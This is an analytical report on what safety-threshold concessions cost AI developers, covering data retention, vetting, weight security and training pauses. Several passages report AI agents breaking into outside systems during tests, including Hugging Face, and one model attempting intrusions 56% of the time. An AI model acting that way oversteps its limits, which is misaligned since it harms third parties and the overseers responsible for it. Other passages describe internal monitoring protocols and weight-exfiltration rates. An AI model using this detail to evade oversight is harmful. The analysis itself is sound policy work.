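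An early version was due out on November 23. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Bloomberg) reports that the cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes. If the software finds something suspicious, the customer gets the details and decides how to respond. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot see the conversations. Anthropic expects the extra storage fees to be "immaterial", but customers now need staff to handle the alerts, and Anthropic has to rely on the customers' judgement.

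Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for their own internal business applications, according to its *Covered Models*. Live classifiers still checked this traffic, but Anthropic could no longer search stored requests for attacks spread across many of them. It had evidently decided that keeping these customers was worth some loss of detection.

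Anthropic predicted in its August Risk Report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. It saw "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors kept offering zero retention. It also raised the issue with investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus it filed on October 26. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points to a discussion of Fable's data-retention issues on page 49. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained competitors.

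The loss from the retention rule is hard to separate from Anthropic's other troubles. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% in the rule's first full quarter. Mowshowitz lists retention among the causes, along with customers' dislike of several Opus models, the strength of Astra and a possible seasonal dip. One percent of that quarter's revenue was $168 million, so even a small share of the slowdown would exceed the whole Glasswing credit budget. Anthropic kept some business from customers who refused the rule, because they could still use other Claude models with zero retention.

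One of those models was about as capable as the ones the rule covers. Anthropic says it may designate a model for retention when the model crosses "capability thresholds that warrant additional safeguards". Its November list contains only Fable and Mythos models. Yet Opus 5.5, which is not on the list, outscored the listed Mythos 5.1 on all three tests of cybersecurity and protein design for which Anthropic published both results:

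| | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, safeguards off | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| On the 30-day retention list | Yes | No | Yes |

Three scores aren't enough to determine whether Opus 5.5 belongs on the list, and Anthropic may have evidence that contradicts them. But leaving it off let Anthropic sell a very capable model to the customers who had turned down Fable, so the decision had commercial value whatever the reason for it.

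### Scarcity, price and computing capacity

Restricted sales can also make money, which would give a developer less reason to avoid a concession and might even lead it to welcome one. Companies that run critical systems will pay a lot for a tool that finds flaws before attackers do. OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, according to Forlini. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to cynics who regard such statements as scaremongering for marketing, and notes that Anthropic released Fable only two months after holding back Mythos Preview.

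Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve everyone. On the day of the Glasswing launch, the newsletter BEP Research argued that the real constraint was hardware, citing the model's price as evidence. If a model needs an unusual amount of computing power, its developer has to charge a lot and can serve few customers. If hardware was the constraint, the restriction cost Anthropic little, since it could not have made the extra sales anyway.

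A chip shortage is a plausible explanation for the restrictions in April and May. It doesn't explain why Anthropic kept restricting Mythos 5 after June 9, when it was selling Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, to the public. Answering a question should take about as much computing power with either model, so a shortage gave Anthropic no reason to sell the public only Fable 5. A shortage also doesn't explain why OpenAI sells Astra widely but withholds certain abilities.

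The evidence on scarcity pricing is mixed. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview, although Anthropic still sells it only to vetted customers. A company trying to profit from scarcity would prefer to keep the price high, but competition may have forced the cut. OpenAI had reduced its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic had predicted in June that many rivals would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. A high launch price followed by steep cuts fits either explanation.

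Anthropic's internal records could show whether a chip shortage led it to restrict Mythos Preview. If it had spare chips in April and May, or expected to have them when it made that decision, a shortage doesn't explain the restriction. If it was already turning away paying customers for its existing models, a general release of Mythos Preview would mostly have displaced other sales. A much higher profit margin on Mythos than on Fable would suggest scarcity pricing, since the two cost about the same to run. To estimate the sales lost to vetting, Anthropic would need to count the applicants it rejected or kept waiting, and find out how many bought Fable or Opus instead and how many went to a competitor.

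## Protecting the model's weights from theft

Classifiers and vetting only affect people who use a model through its developer. Someone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere without either safeguard, so a developer that concedes a threshold has to protect the weights too. Stopping criminals and corporate spies mostly takes money and staff. Stopping a determined foreign government would also slow the developer's own research, and Anthropic has only begun to test by how much.

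### What a thief gains

Running a model costs far less than training it. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, and put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Besides the weights, a thief would need to know the model's architecture (the structure of its calculations), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

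Theft is also permanent, because a developer can't change a copy on someone else's computer the way it can retrain its classifiers after a jailbreak. With biological weapons, Anthropic worried most about a model giving help over a long period, because the work has many steps and often fails. A stolen copy would keep answering the thief's follow-up questions indefinitely.

### RAND's five security levels

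RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It then defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
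| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
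| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The attackers at SL4 are states that can run such operations more than 100 times a year. Those at SL5 are far more capable, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion.

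RAND's experts mostly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer that pays for SL4 or SL5 therefore can't be sure of getting the protection that level is meant to provide.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is closest to RAND's SL3. Anthropic narrowed the standard shortly before it released Claude Opus 4. It then aimed to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most of its own employees, but not state programs that target Anthropic specifically or employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. SL3 does cover those employees, who are the best placed to steal the weights.

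Anthropic left out targeted state attacks because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to what a state could already do. That is plausible when the threshold concerns help for people with a basic scientific education, but much less so for a model that can automate AI research, which a rival government would badly want. A developer that concedes a higher threshold therefore has to defend against much stronger attackers, and its security costs rise steeply. Anthropic has since removed SL4 from its commitments.

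### What ASL-3 security required

Most of Anthropic's 100 or more new controls are established practice at other security-conscious companies. An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval for a permission that expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore can't reach the weights without fooling someone else.

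Under Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures, staff laptops run only approved programs. Changes to sensitive code need a cryptographic signature, and some need extra reviews. Anthropic uses Claude to help with routine reviews. The company reported that it had introduced these measures "without significantly reducing engineering velocity", though this is its own judgement.

In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range that the ASL-3 standard had anticipated. The 5.2% also includes people who protect customer data and other company secrets. Anthropic would need many of them even without a capability threshold, so only part of the cost of the security staff comes from conceding one.

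Companies that run Anthropic's models on their own platforms also have to spend money, because Anthropic requires them to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and protection against insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by an outside critic, argues that this isn't enough because Amazon, Google and Microsoft host the weights, and ASL-3 is supposed to withstand corporate espionage teams, which would include theirs. Anthropic's deputy head of information security responded to the post, but the critic was unsure what to make of the reply.

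If the critic is right, Anthropic would have to protect the weights from the owners of the machines that run them. Confidential computing might do this, because the chip decrypts the weights only inside itself, where the owners can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step, but it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

### How a bandwidth limit slows a theft

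One of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls, which the company described as more experimental, limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The control depends on the size of the weights, which can take up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or more for a frontier model. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise a file that large or pass it on in conversation, the way they could an idea or an algorithm.

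The minimum time for a theft is the size of the weights divided by the rate at which data can leave. In one of RAND's examples, an approved researcher can run any code on the weights but take out only 1 gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, stealing 1,000 gigabytes of weights would take 1,000 months, or about 83 years. RAND suggests giving this quota to no more than about 50 accounts. A thief who controlled all 50 could finish in 20 months.

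A thief may not need the whole file of weights. A model often still performs well with its weights rounded to four bits each, and part of a model may be enough to provide a dangerous ability. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a useful copy could be a tenth of the full size or smaller.

| Accounts the thief controls | Time to take 1,000 GB | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 years | 8 years |
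| 50 | 20 months | 2 months |

Two months is not long, although a security team should notice 50 accounts using their full quota. RAND also suggests a stricter limit, under which all researchers together take out less than 1% of the weights' size each year, or 10 gigabytes for this model. Even the smaller theft would then take at least ten years, but a single researcher using 1 gigabyte a month would exceed the whole company's limit.

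Selling access to the model makes it harder to keep a low limit on outgoing data, because the limit has to leave room for customers' answers. If a developer sends out a terabyte of answers a day, a limit that allows this would in principle also let a thief take a terabyte of weights in a day. Taking them that fast would mean blocking every customer's answers, which someone would notice. A real thief would therefore have to use the spare capacity that the developer keeps for busy periods.

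*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests that developers could set stricter limits on outgoing data without cutting off customers, because text compresses much more than weights do. The most capable model would send only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about bandwidth limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, others ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. In May 2025, Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them low enough that a thief would find it very hard to take the weights before anyone noticed. The limits had also already helped by forcing staff to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why.

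### Whether the weights deserved priority

Karnofsky gave the ASL-3 security effort a mixed verdict in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought it was good that the policy had led Anthropic to build up its security staff and skills faster, and he considered the bandwidth limits "a pretty good bet". But he worried that Anthropic had concentrated on a few measures for protecting the weights and neglected the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect everything a company has.

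Anthropic's staff also disagreed about the goal. Some believed that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky thought unrealistic in the time available. Others aimed only to stop less sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thought Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without the bandwidth limits. If so, the limits, which were the most distinctive part of ASL-3 security, went beyond what the concession required.

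Anthropic later put much more effort into general security. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in early April 2026 its security team began directing a company-wide project that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

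Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers had spent three months on the project, their work would have totaled about 37 years. Anthropic has not published the actual total or estimated what the delayed features would have earned.

The project did not follow from a formal threshold, and it began before the incidents of July 2026, in which Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. Anthropic said it started the project because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, employees were using far more autonomous agents, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly. A more capable model thus increased the need for security without Anthropic conceding a threshold, and the company would probably have borne much of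 this cost whatever its threshold tests had found.

Anthropic used the time to cut the number of accounts with permanent access to weights or customer data, retire old systems and block all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It was doing this basic work a year after activating ASL-3, which supports Karnofsky's worry about what the earlier effort had neglected.

### Isolated networks and slower research

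Tighter security requires spending on guards, audits and extra security engineers. It can also slow research while competitors keep going, which is hard to make up for with money. RAND expected SL4 to require "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it.

Some of this loss begins at SL3, where RAND would stop even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. Much of the popular software for finding bugs or studying how a model works needs that access, so researchers would have to replace it or use it in an isolated room. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access, while others thought such a small number unnecessary or impractical.

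At SL5, a developer would have to reorganise its research around security. The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues wrote with security staff from AI companies and people with government experience would require all work on a protected model to take place on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in a "weight enclave", a still more isolated part of that network where only tested and approved code could run. Nobody could bring a phone, camera or microphone into the protected rooms.

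Each enclave must fit within one building and may not have a direct network connection to another enclave. Staff would have to carry encrypted drives between buildings to move more data than the bandwidth limit allows. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions might prevent training one model across several sites. They suggest that sites could exchange training updates once a day by courier, but call the idea speculative.

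A developer also couldn't sell the protected model over the internet in the usual way. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company close to automating its own AI research, and they expect it to earn more from using the model internally than from selling it. For such a company, the lost sales would matter less than the slower research.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates, Anthropic planned a mock research environment under extreme security to find out how much the security would slow research. In May 2026, it moved the deadline from that month to the end of September to free people for general security improvements. After initial discussions, it was also sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

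On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had broadly met the goal. Staff had built prototype isolated environments and were running real kinds of work in them to test "what productivity cost they'll incur", but the company gave no figure. Staff had also identified which systems would take longest to change, and the company planned to start running models in isolated environments soon.

Any estimate of the slowdown from these prototypes would probably be too low. Anthropic did not focus on matching physical security, so the tests may leave out much of the delay from guarded entrances, device bans and escorts. But researchers may work faster once they get used to the restrictions and have better tools.

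### The price of SL4 and SL5

Nobody appears to have published a cost estimate for SL4. In a proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, some of the people who devised RAND's levels expect full-scale SL5 facilities to require "tens of billions in funding".

That figure is a poor guide to what a concession would cost a developer. It covers the construction of large data centres, which AI companies build anyway, and the proposal doesn't separate the extra cost of security. The government would also own the facilities, so taxpayers might bear much of the expense. The proposal's economic case for this arrangement is that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and that a company falls behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't.

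Money alone wouldn't be enough. RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. According to Thiergart and colleagues, a private company can't vet employees as thoroughly as a government can, and only governments and their contractors can get the strongest network encryption devices. The company would also need chips with security features that take manufacturers years to develop.

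A developer could protect a finished model sooner than it could protect its research. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, builders could use proven technology to make very secure data centres that only run models. Because these centres would have fixed software and limited connections, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not replace an ordinary commercial service.

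AI companies may also need SL5 before they can reach it. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, but Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as early as 2027. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect weights from state-backed attackers within about two years unless Anthropic paused development, potentially for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

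## Paused training and delayed release

In August 2026, OpenAI held back part of its research because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A developer can build most of the safeguards for a lower threshold while it trains a model, since they only have to work by the release date. After a Critical finding, OpenAI can do much less of that work alongside training, because it needs safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to sell.

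According to OpenAI, a model with Critical cyber abilities could do severe harm either because someone misuses it or because it carries out an attack that nobody asked for. Keeping the model off the market prevents most misuse by outsiders, but an unrequested attack is possible as soon as staff run the model with tools. OpenAI had seen this in July, when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face.

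Spending more can shorten the wait but can't remove it. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the new requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

### Astra's delay, date by date

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, including some training for Astra. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The tasks often involve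 running code, which gives a model many chances to attack something.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra and paused any internal work on the model where that work did not yet meet its stricter controls. It also told the White House it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

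On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It said that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure. It restarted the large run on August 28 and rated Astra Critical on September 1. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that, on the day of the rating, OpenAI would say only that a broadly available version was coming soon. The release began on September 3.

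### Two causes for one delay

The threshold caused only part of this delay, because OpenAI was already slowing down when it published the August 7 notice. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

OpenAI's accounts of the two-week pause differ slightly. On August 18 it presented the pause as part of its response to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. On September 1 it said it had paused the training after the incident to harden its systems, and Fortune gave the same cause.

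| What OpenAI held back or slowed | When | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using the internet in research clusters | Straight after the incident, with some work resuming quickly | Hugging Face |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Mainly Hugging Face |
| Astra work that did not meet the stricter controls | From August 7, with much still on hold on August 18 | Threshold |
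| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Both, in unknown shares |
| All use of Astra with tools, through extra monitoring | From August 7 | Threshold |

The threshold delayed Astra's release by at most 27 days, and that assumes nothing else held the model back after August 7. The actual delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI would have needed some of that time to test and prepare any new model. OpenAI hasn't said when it originally planned to release Astra.

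The formal rating seems to have added little to the delay. OpenAI announced it four days after restarting the large run and two days before the release. The company had already stopped work and tightened its controls because of its earlier precautionary concession.

The extra monitoring slows work for longer than any of the pauses. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring increases the computing needed for the inference it covers by roughly 20%. With a fixed number of chips, the company would get about a sixth less of this work done in the same time.

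OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of the threshold, OpenAI extended the monitoring to everything else that staff do with Astra and tools, so the concession accounts for only part of the 20%.

### What a few weeks are worth

A model doesn't stay the best for long. The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which GPT-4 led for about a year, until February 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If a competitor's next release date is fixed, a four-week delay would shorten a typical lead by more than half.

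Short leads also make a delay easier to recover from, since a developer that misses one chance to lead can expect another soon. The index measures test scores rather than sales, and a developer sometimes overtakes its own earlier model. Astra was delayed but still strong enough that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists it among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026.

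Sales also depend heavily on new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If a model earns most of its money in its first 26 weeks and its successor's release date doesn't move, a four-week delay removes about 15% of that period. But customers often switch to the newest Claude from an older one, so most of the 80% isn't extra revenue. Anthropic would have kept some of it without the new models.

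Prices are also falling while a developer waits. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, or roughly 15% a month. Some of that fall may come from customers choosing cheaper models, so the price of any single model may have fallen more slowly.

### A worked example

A rough estimate of the sales lost to a delay is daily revenue times the share the new model would add times the number of days.

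Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If a new model would add 10%, or $18.3 million a day, a 28-day delay would cost about $0.5 billion, or 3% of the quarter's revenue.

Only the revenue figure, which Mowshowitz takes from Bloomberg, is real. The 10% is an assumption. The 28 days are also assumed, though they are close to the longest delay that the threshold could have caused for Astra. The example uses Anthropic's revenue because its accounts are public, so the result is not an estimate of what OpenAI lost. Changing the two assumptions gives a wide range:

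| Revenue the new model would add | 14-day delay | 28-day delay | 42-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.13 billion | $0.26 billion | $0.38 billion |
| 10% | $0.26 billion | $0.51 billion | $0.77 billion |
| 20% | $0.51 billion | $1.02 billion | $1.53 billion |

Some of these sales would be postponed rather than lost. If the developer also releases the next model four weeks late, the delayed model stays on sale for as long as planned. But according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use. Sales to these customers can be lost permanently, because a customer who did August's work with another model won't pay to do it again in September.

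Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in that half-year. If those costs fell in proportion to sales, losing $0.5 billion of revenue would reduce profit by about $0.23 billion. But Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the computers, so it might save far less. If it saved nothing, the loss would be more than 25% of the quarter's adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion.

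A pause in training can also leave rented chips idle. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so leaving a tenth of that capacity unused for 28 days would waste about $140 million. A developer can avoid much of this waste by reassigning the chips to customers or other research. OpenAI, for example, continued smaller training runs while its largest was paused.

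The estimate may be too low if customers leave for a competitor and stay there. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, so losing even a small customer early could be expensive. The estimate also leaves out later models. The runs OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so any sales lost to that part of the delay would come after Astra's own release.

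The pause may have benefited OpenAI. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Customers who let an agent work on their own systems have good reason to pay for that difference. But OpenAI credits the improvement to alignment work that had been going on for much longer than the pause, so it is unclear how much the extra weeks contributed.

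### Delays without a threshold

Developers also delay models that they have not found to cross a threshold. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed the start of its next model's pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic was using the time to improve alignment and protect its weights better. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

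Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He considered a six-week delay substantial because only a few months often separate the leading US companies. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

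According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That delay was about twice as long as the nine weeks between the launch of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5. Anthropic has not put a dollar figure on either delay. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

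### How firm the commitments are

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a halt for a Critical model, but in August the company stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. This may well satisfy the framework, since OpenAI listed stricter controls on the day it announced its concern. But it also means that a developer that promises to halt can instead pause only some of its work, and decide how much and for how long.

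Most other commitments are looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One principle behind the criteria is that a company should commit to pausing development or deployment if it can't control a risk to the required level. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

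Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. An outsider therefore can't easily predict whether a company will pause, or show afterwards that it should have paused.

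These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic delayed training in the autumn of 2026, although in February it had dropped its commitment to pause. A developer with a vaguely worded framework can still stop work when its leaders think the danger is serious enough, but competitors and governments have less reason to count on it.

Outsiders may be unable to check that a pause took place. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. Its author believes that Anthropic did delay something, because its prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But Anthropic chose both dates, and it alone will decide when its security is good enough to begin.

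## Competitors that make no comparable concession

A developer that concedes a threshold has to pay for classifiers, vetting and security, and accept delays, whatever its competitors do. If they make no comparable concession, it may also lose customers to them, and attackers can still use their models. This is a collective action problem because every developer might prefer that all of them concede, but each does better for itself by not conceding.

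### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each have a model that may have crossed a threshold, and each decides whether to concede that it has. A developer that concedes spends c on safeguards. Each concession also gives both developers a safety benefit b, because a catastrophe caused by either model would hurt them both, for example through public anger or harsh new laws. A developer that concedes alone loses business worth t to its rival.

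If both concede, each gets 2b − c. If only one concedes, it gets b − c − t and its rival gets b + t. If neither does, each gets 0. With c = 3, t = 4 and b = 2, the results are:

| | Rival concedes | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer concedes | 1 each | Developer −5, rival 6 |
| Developer withholds | Developer 6, rival −5 | 0 each |

If the rival concedes, the developer gets 1 by conceding and 6 by withholding. If the rival withholds, the developer gets −5 by conceding and 0 by withholding. Withholding is better by 5 in both cases. In general, a developer that concedes gains b and gives up c + t, so withholding is better whenever b is less than c + t. Yet both developers gain from conceding together whenever 2b is more than c. When both conditions hold, as they do here, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

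With these numbers neither developer would concede, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so several times. One possible reason is that the lower thresholds impose little burden. If c and t were 0.5 each, a developer would gain 2 and give up only 1, so it would concede whatever its rival did. Anthropic did find the burden of ASL-3 reasonable. The first set of numbers fits higher thresholds better, because the safeguards there could slow research for years. All these figures are invented, though, and b is especially hard to estimate because it depends on catastrophes that haven't happened.

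### Earlier models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of "enmity", which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for them as a disaster.

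If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because closely matched teams cut their precautions to stay ahead.

That last result raises a problem for safety frameworks, because a developer that concedes a threshold tells its rivals how capable its model is. But Armstrong and colleagues assumed a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies overtake each other every few weeks. Their result also concerns information about capabilities, while information about safeguards could help, because a developer needs it to tell whether its rivals are doing their share.

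In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied the idea to companies. They argued that competition leads AI companies to build less safe systems than they would prefer. They also asked why drug companies, which also want to be first, don't race to the bottom on safety. The answer they found most plausible was that regulators, courts and customers penalize drug companies for their failures.

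Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that help companies cooperate. One is trust, and the other four concern the payoffs in the table: companies gain a lot by cooperating together, lose little by cooperating alone, gain little by exploiting a rival's cooperation, and suffer badly if nobody cooperates. A smaller t helps with two of these, since t is both what the lone conceder loses and what its rival gains.

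The argument assumes that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that later entrants often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and from how the market responds. If that is true of AI, a developer that concedes the threshold loses less by falling behind.

### Changing the assumptions

Developers face the same choice with each new model, so each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose each concedes until the other withholds, then withholds forever. A developer that withholds first gets 6 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps conceding gets 1 every round. If p is the chance of another round, conceding every time is worth an expected total of 1/(1 − p), which is at least 6 when p is at least 5/6, or about 83%. If the rival takes two rounds to notice the withholding, the first developer to withhold can get 6 twice, and p has to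 be at least about 91% for conceding to be worth as much.

Cheating could easily go unnoticed for that long. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it is very hard for Anthropic to know what safeguards its competitors have, and often even how capable their models are. A competitor that reports that its model is below the threshold may be right. Askell and colleagues also warned that very rapid progress would make the choice more like a game played only once, in which companies have less reason to cooperate.

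Customers who prefer a developer with safeguards would reduce t, and could make it negative. In the example, the lone conceder gives up 3 for a benefit of 2 even when t = 0, so it would have to win business worth more than 1 from its rival to come out ahead. Askell and colleagues doubted that customers could judge the safety of complex AI systems well enough to reward it. Customers also have little reason to pay for other people's protection. A bank may well pay more for an AI agent that won't break into its systems, but a classifier that stops a stranger from making a weapon does little for the bank except block some of its requests.

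Developers also differ in capability and size. When teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 if the enmity is 1 and 0.6 if the enmity is 0.5. A leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe, but leads at the frontier are now short. For a small developer, c takes up a larger share of revenue.

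Open-weight developers can make an agreement between the other two pointless. They publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models without the developer's safeguards. If an open-weight model has the same dangerous ability, attackers will use it instead. If this halves b to 1, two developers that both concede get 2 − 3 = −1 each, and would be better off if neither conceded. They may also lose customers to the open model, as Anthropic did when its models refused to help Hugging Face respond to an attack.

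This applies only once the open model has caught up. Until then, a concession still keeps the capability from most attackers and gives defenders time to repair their systems, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

### Which rivals have comparable safeguards

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework. Safeguards already in use are better evidence than frameworks, which are mostly promises and often loosely worded. In February 2026, Anthropic said that some companies had built bioweapon classifiers similar to its own, and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example.

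OpenAI is the clearest match, although the two companies are strict about different things:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Treats its top models as CB-1 and runs classifiers | Has treated its top models as High since July 2025, with safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | No threshold in its policy, but uses classifiers and vetted access | Rated Astra Critical; uses safeguards, vetted access and monitoring of internal use |
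| Storing business customers' conversations | 30 days for Mythos-class models, with some exceptions | Promised approved customers zero retention on its most capable models |

OpenAI has formally conceded a cybersecurity threshold that Anthropic's policy doesn't contain. Anthropic had listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, but Williams and Freund note that it removed the reference in February 2026. A company can therefore have strong safeguards without a concession, so counting concessions alone would make Anthropic look laxer than it is.

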